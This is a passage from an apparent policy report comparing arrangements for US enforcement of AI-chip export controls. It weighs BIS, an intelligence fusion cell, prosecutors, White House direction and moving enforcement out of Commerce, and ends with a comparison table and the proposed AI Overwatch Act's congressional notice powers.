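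Most of the penalty money comes from a few large companies. BIS imposed about $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, of which Applied Materials owed $252 million. Hiring another agent does not produce another case that large. About $216 million of the 2025 total also came from criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution, which BIS cannot obtain without prosecutors.

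Fines are a poor way to judge agents because they reward investigating rich American companies rather than Hong Kong shell companies with no money to collect. An end-use check that leads BIS to block a buyer's next order can keep thousands of chips out of China, even though it may bring in no money.

### Keeping BIS in the lead

A larger BIS could take charge without a new law. It already has the licence files and agents with arrest powers, and it can impose civil penalties or stop a shipment with a letter. Chung (2025), in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, counts BIS's long relationships with chipmakers, cloud companies and shippers among the country's main advantages. A company that would call its lawyers if the FBI contacted it may be willing to ask BIS for advice about an unusual order.

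The main objection to BIS leading is that it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes exports. A separate Commerce agency, the International Trade Administration, does the promoting, and the Senate draft would give it $590 million, more than it would give BIS. But both agencies report to the Commerce secretary, who can hold back a restriction because it would reduce an American company's sales.

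Christian Chung, a former intelligence officer, blames this double role for delays to several restrictions, including the rule on companies at least half owned by parties on the Entity List. He also cites reports that the government let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China partly because of commercial concerns.

The conflict is real, and it extends beyond Commerce. BIS issued the ownership rule soon after Chung wrote, but the administration then suspended it as part of a trade truce with Beijing, and President Trump announced the H200 sales to China. A different enforcement agency would have been bound by both decisions.

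Delays over individual companies are a better argument against Commerce leading. Other departments reportedly wanted Megaspeed listed for months, and the president had not publicly decided to leave the company alone. Giving BIS 370 more enforcement staff would not have got it listed any sooner.

BIS can therefore fail in two ways. It can miss a violation because it has too few people or too little information, as it nearly did in the Gatekeeper case, or it can know about a suspect and not act. Money, analysts and intelligence help it catch violations, but getting it to act on a known suspect requires someone who can force a decision.

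### Reviving the Export Enforcement Coordination Center

President Obama created the Export Enforcement Coordination Center by executive order in 2010 to coordinate the agencies' enforcement work. It sits in the Department of Homeland Security, which supplies its director. Commerce and Justice supply the deputies, and the intelligence agencies send a liaison. The order gave the centre a broad mandate, including resolving disputes and passing information between investigators and intelligence agencies. Chung argues that it has done little beyond keeping agencies' investigations from interfering with one another.

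The centre deconflicts investigations by matching the names that agencies submit. Suppose BIS submits the name of a Kuala Lumpur reseller it is investigating. If Homeland Security Investigations has submitted the same name, the centre tells both agencies, and they agree on who will do what. Without this check, an undercover agent from one agency could try to buy chips from an undercover agent from another.

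Agencies may each find a different part of the same network. BIS might have identified a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, and Homeland Security a freight company in Hong Kong. Because the names do not match, the two agencies keep investigating separately. The Treasury may have a bank report showing that one account in Shenzhen pays both companies, but someone has to look for the connection. The centre would need its own analysts to do that, with access to all three agencies' records.

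Reviving the centre would be quick, because the president would not have to create anything and its mandate already covers most of the work. It would also put the coordination outside Commerce. But the centre has no authority over the agencies, and it cannot open a case, subpoena a bank or restrict a buyer. An agency that wants to keep a promising lead can submit a name late or leave it out. BIS agents also have reason to doubt that a centre in Homeland Security would be neutral, because that department's investigators compete with them for cases.

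The centre could not have prevented the overlap with Singapore in the Megaspeed investigation either, because its database of American cases does not include Singaporean ones.

### Putting intelligence officers inside BIS

Chung would start with about ten people. BIS would host a fusion cell made up of its own enforcement officers and staff lent by the CIA, the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which studies satellite images) and the Treasury's intelligence office. He argues that the agencies could arrange this through written agreements among themselves, with no new law or budget. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, would lend secure rooms and computers until BIS had its own.

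BIS already gets intelligence. Its Information Triage Unit reviews secret and public information about foreign buyers, and intelligence officers join teams working on particular companies. But Chung describes most of this intelligence as one-off reports that arrive by email, phone or briefing book, often after the violation. An intelligence officer who sits next to a BIS analyst could ask whether anyone has heard of a new buyer on the day it appears.

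The National Security Agency has already helped automate part of this. In October 2024 BIS began using the Commerce Screening System, which compares the foreign parties in every licence application with some intelligence records. Staff had previously done these checks by hand for about 800 applications a year. Axelrod said the system screened more than 7,300 applications in two months and flagged over 420 that needed a closer look.

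At that rate, 40,000 applications a year would produce about 2,300 flags. Ten intelligence officers reviewing them all would each handle about one every working day and have little time for anything else. The system also misses buyers who never apply for a licence, so the cell would be more useful if it looked for them and left routine screening to the software.

Chung wants the cell to do several things that BIS now rarely does. It would map smuggling routes, look for hidden owners, and plan evasion schemes from a Chinese buyer's point of view so that BIS could close the gaps first. It would also remove secret details from some reports so that sellers and allied governments could read them. A server builder might learn, for example, that a smuggling network tends to give its front companies similar names.

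He suggests sharing more with the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, which matter because they make chips or chipmaking machines. Singapore and Malaysia matter at least as much for catching diverted chips.

Companies may be reluctant to report a suspicious customer if they think intelligence officers will read the report. Chung proposes three safeguards. BIS would keep companies' compliance reports separate from the system used to tell intelligence agencies what to look for, and different staff would handle each. Inspectors general or independent reviewers would check that nobody misused company data. The government would limit the intelligence officers' role to foreign evasion and keep them away from American companies' own business.

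If BIS applied the separation too strictly, it could defeat much of the purpose, because intelligence officers could not help to explain sellers' reports of strange orders. BIS could let these officers see the foreign buyer's name and address, but not the seller's prices, designs or other customers. The inspector general could then check a sample of requests to see whether staff had followed the rule.

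A fusion cell would help BIS notice violations earlier, but it would not make anyone act on them. Chung hopes that precise intelligence would ease the conflict inside Commerce, because officials could restrict a few proven offenders instead of whole markets. That may work for small front companies, but it seems less likely to work when the suspect is one of the region's largest buyers of American chips and the officials who object already know the evidence.

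The agencies could also take their people back. Chung admits that intelligence officers will treat export enforcement as secondary unless the White House ranks it high on the secret list of intelligence priorities. He also says a revived Coordination Center could house the new cell. That would give the centre the analysts it lacks, but the officers would work in Homeland Security, further from BIS's licence files.

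### Letting prosecutors lead

Justice and Commerce started a version of this in February 2023 with the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, led jointly by the Justice Department's National Security Division and BIS. According to the Commerce Department's announcement, it brought together the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and 14 US attorneys' offices in 12 regions. It later grew to 17 locations and added the Defense Department's criminal investigators. Prosecutors in each location worked with agents from the start of a case, so the agents knew early what evidence a court would need.

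The strike force had brought 26 criminal cases by the end of 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Enforcement*. That is about one a year for each location. Axelrod said it was charging 50 per cent more such cases than the government had in the previous two years. But many of the cases concerned parts for Russian or Iranian weapons, and some might have gone ahead without the strike force. A count of charges also does not measure whether less technology got through.

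It is unclear whether the strike force is still active. The published tally stops at the end of 2024, and Kessler credited BIS agents in July 2026 testimony with helping to bring the Super Micro indictment but did not mention the strike force.

The Justice Department has since created its own body, the Super Intelligence Task Force, whose name uses the administration's new term for AI. Attorney General Todd Blanche set it up in a memorandum of 13 October 2026. It will organise the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, keep its offices from interfering with one another's work, and recommend priorities. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* lists only parts of the Justice Department as members, so the task force can settle a dispute between two US attorneys but not one between the FBI and BIS.

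The task force's work also extends well beyond chips, so chip smuggling could easily become one subject among many. The memorandum covers the misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, and the task force will advise on AI legislation.

When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an AI case and again before they bring charges or settle. The memorandum says this should not slow cases down, and prosecutors can skip the notice in an emergency. National Law Review expects some delay anyway, and says defence lawyers will gain another place in Washington to argue their clients' cases. Given the dispute over Nvidia's reported contact with investigators, the task force should keep a record of every such approach.

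Prosecutors have powers that BIS lacks, including grand juries and, with a judge's approval, wiretaps. They are not responsible for promoting exports. They must also prove their claims in court, which protects defendants from weak or political cases. These are good reasons for prosecutors to run criminal investigations.

Prosecutors are less suited to running the whole effort, because they want to finish a case and BIS may need to stop a shipment before the case is done. A prosecutor who is six months from charging a broker has reason to oppose a public order against the broker's main customer. Grand jury secrecy also limits what prosecutors can share with BIS, and many of the people responsible are in China, so US prosecutors cannot bring them to trial.

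### Direction from the White House or the intelligence chief

President Trump announced a separate Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate the government's approach to AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, the other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

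Trump announced the Force on social media five days after signing an executive order on 29 September. ExecutiveGov attributes the Force to that order, but according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the order changed the government's name for AI and began work on a new legal definition. This leaves the Force's powers uncertain. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, complained that nobody yet knew what authority Clayton's new role would have.

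The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government should do, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). If the period began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. Export enforcement is not among the main tasks Trump gave the Force. Neither Commerce nor Justice is represented among its named leaders, although Justice's task force will be in regular contact with it.

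Clayton does have useful experience. He ran criminal enforcement as a US attorney in New York and civil enforcement as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. As intelligence chief, he can also help decide how much attention the agencies give to chip smuggling.

Only the White House can overrule every department in the executive branch. If the Treasury wants to list a company and Commerce does not, an official acting for the president can set a date for a decision. The White House has already bypassed Commerce on policy. The Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and defence staff, reportedly wrote the November 2026 rule that BIS published under its own name. BIS must now interpret and enforce that rule, and its staff may struggle to explain choices they did not make.

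Running individual cases from the White House would be dangerous. A president who can order an investigation of one company can also stop the investigation of another, perhaps during trade talks or after a call from its chief executive. Even the suspicion of such interference would help defendants. The judge in the Gatekeeper case has already demanded White House records, and defence lawyers would ask for far more if White House staff had chosen whom to charge. Congress would also find it harder to question presidential advisers than Commerce officials, whom it regularly calls to testify.

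As an intelligence chief, Clayton could provide leads and decide what information the agencies share, but BIS or the Justice Department would still have to build the case. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA police and subpoena powers, to keep it from becoming a domestic police force.

### Moving enforcement out of Commerce

People who want to move export enforcement to a different agency often cite how the Treasury changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Chung says it went from a slow department that reacted to events to one that gathered its own intelligence and went after terrorists' money. He wants BIS to make a similar change.

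The Treasury lost most of its agents in this period. In 2003 the Customs Service and the Secret Service moved to the new Department of Homeland Security, and most of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms went to Justice. In 2004 Congress gave the Treasury an under secretary for terrorism and financial crimes. The under secretary's office brought together the officials who ran sanctions, those who received banks' suspicious activity reports, and a new intelligence office with access to secret information.

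Putting them together let the Treasury act on intelligence without waiting for a trial. In September 2005 it named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern because of its North Korean customers. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, the authorities in Macau froze about $25 million in North Korean funds, and banks elsewhere began to avoid North Korean business. The Treasury arrested nobody and relied on foreign banks' fear of losing access to dollars.

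BIS has some of the same leverage, because foreign data centres fear losing access to American chips. But the Treasury's success does not show that moving export enforcement to another department would help, because the Treasury kept its sanctions officials in the same department and gave them an intelligence office and a senior leader. BIS already has a senior leader, the under secretary, so the closest equivalent today would be the fusion cell that Chung proposes.

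Moving enforcement to the Treasury could still make it more independent. The Treasury does not promote chip sales, and it reportedly wanted to restrict Megaspeed before Commerce did. Enforcement staff would also have easier access to the reports that banks file with the Treasury, although BIS already sees many of them. By December 2024, BIS analysts had reviewed more than 1,400 reports that banks had marked as possible export evasion, and had used over 160 of them to start a case, advance one or propose a listing.

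But the Treasury has other interests. It looks after financial markets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's trade talks with China in 2025. Another Treasury secretary might want to delay a listing. Homeland Security has no such role in trade talks, but its investigators also handle drugs, immigration and child exploitation, and the department could move them from export cases to whichever of these is most urgent.

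The Export Control Reform Act gives its main powers to the Commerce secretary, so Congress would have to change the law to transfer them and decide whether to move licensing as well. If only the enforcement agents moved, they would have to ask Commerce for licence files, which recalls the long fight between Customs and Commerce. If licensing moved with them, thousands of ordinary exporters would have to deal with a new department. Either way, staff would spend a year or more on new computers, managers and agreements while smuggling continued.

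### Comparing the arrangements

Suppose an analyst learns on Monday that a Chinese company on the Entity List has paid a Malaysian company that has 5,000 AI chips. Another 5,000 chips are due to ship on Friday. BIS could check the licence and, if its leaders agreed, send the supplier a letter stopping the sale. The Coordination Center could find out who else was investigating the buyer. A fusion cell might learn where the first 5,000 chips went. Prosecutors could subpoena the bank records, but they might prefer to let Friday's shipment go and follow it. The White House could order Commerce to send the letter.

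| Arrangement | Access to data | Speed | Legal power | Independence from export promotion | Accountability | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger BIS | Strong on licences, weaker on intelligence | Days, if its leaders agree | Civil penalties and restrictions; needs Justice for charges | Weak | Inspector general, Congress | One to two years to hire and train |
| Stronger Coordination Center | Broad, if agencies contribute | Depends on its members | None of its own | Fairly strong | Shared among agencies, so easy to evade | Months |
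| Fusion cell in BIS | Broadest | Fast at finding leads | The same as BIS | Weak | Needs outside reviews of company data | Months for ten people |
| Prosecutors | Strong within a case, but hard to share | Often years | Criminal charges, warrants, forfeiture | Strong | Courts | Little; the offices exist |
| White House or intelligence chief | Strong on intelligence | Fast when the president takes an interest | Acts through other agencies | Depends on the president's trade policy | Weakest | Months |
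| Enforcement outside Commerce | Poor unless licence files move too | Slow at first | The same as BIS, once Congress transfers it | Stronger | Depends on the new department | Several years |

On these tests, BIS should keep the lead on licences, inspections and civil restrictions. A small fusion cell is the cheapest way to improve its information. Prosecutors should lead once there is a realistic prospect of criminal charges. Moving enforcement to another agency would take the longest and interrupt the work, so it makes sense only if Commerce keeps blocking restrictions after Congress gives BIS the staff it needs.

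That combination still leaves BIS under a secretary who promotes exports. A narrow power outside Commerce could deal with this. For instance, if two other departments asked for a restriction, a named White House official could be required to decide within 30 days and give Congress written reasons. The official would settle disagreements between departments but would not choose whom to investigate. This would have helped with a case like Megaspeed's, but it would not help if the president himself preferred the sale.

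### What the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress

The AI Overwatch Act, the other chip measure planned for the defence bill, could give Congress a say in such cases. Under the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, Commerce would have to tell Congress before licensing advanced chips for China and certain other countries. Congress would then have 30 days to block the licence by passing a joint resolution. The final terms could differ.

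The president could veto the resolution, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales since the 1970s but has never used it to block a sale. In 2019 it passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. The threat of a public vote can still lead an administration to change or delay a sale.

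The notices might help enforcement more than the votes would. BIS expected its January rule to bring only about two more applications a week for sales to China. If each notice named the buyer, the quantity and the site, committee staff could later ask BIS whether anyone had inspected the chips, and why Commerce had approved a buyer that another department distrusted. Companies would want the details kept confidential, and the 30-day wait would delay legitimate sales.

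The Act would not inform Congress about chips smuggled without a licence, or about decisions not to restrict a company. To learn of these, committees would still depend on hearings, inspectors general and officials willing to complain in public, as Bessent did.
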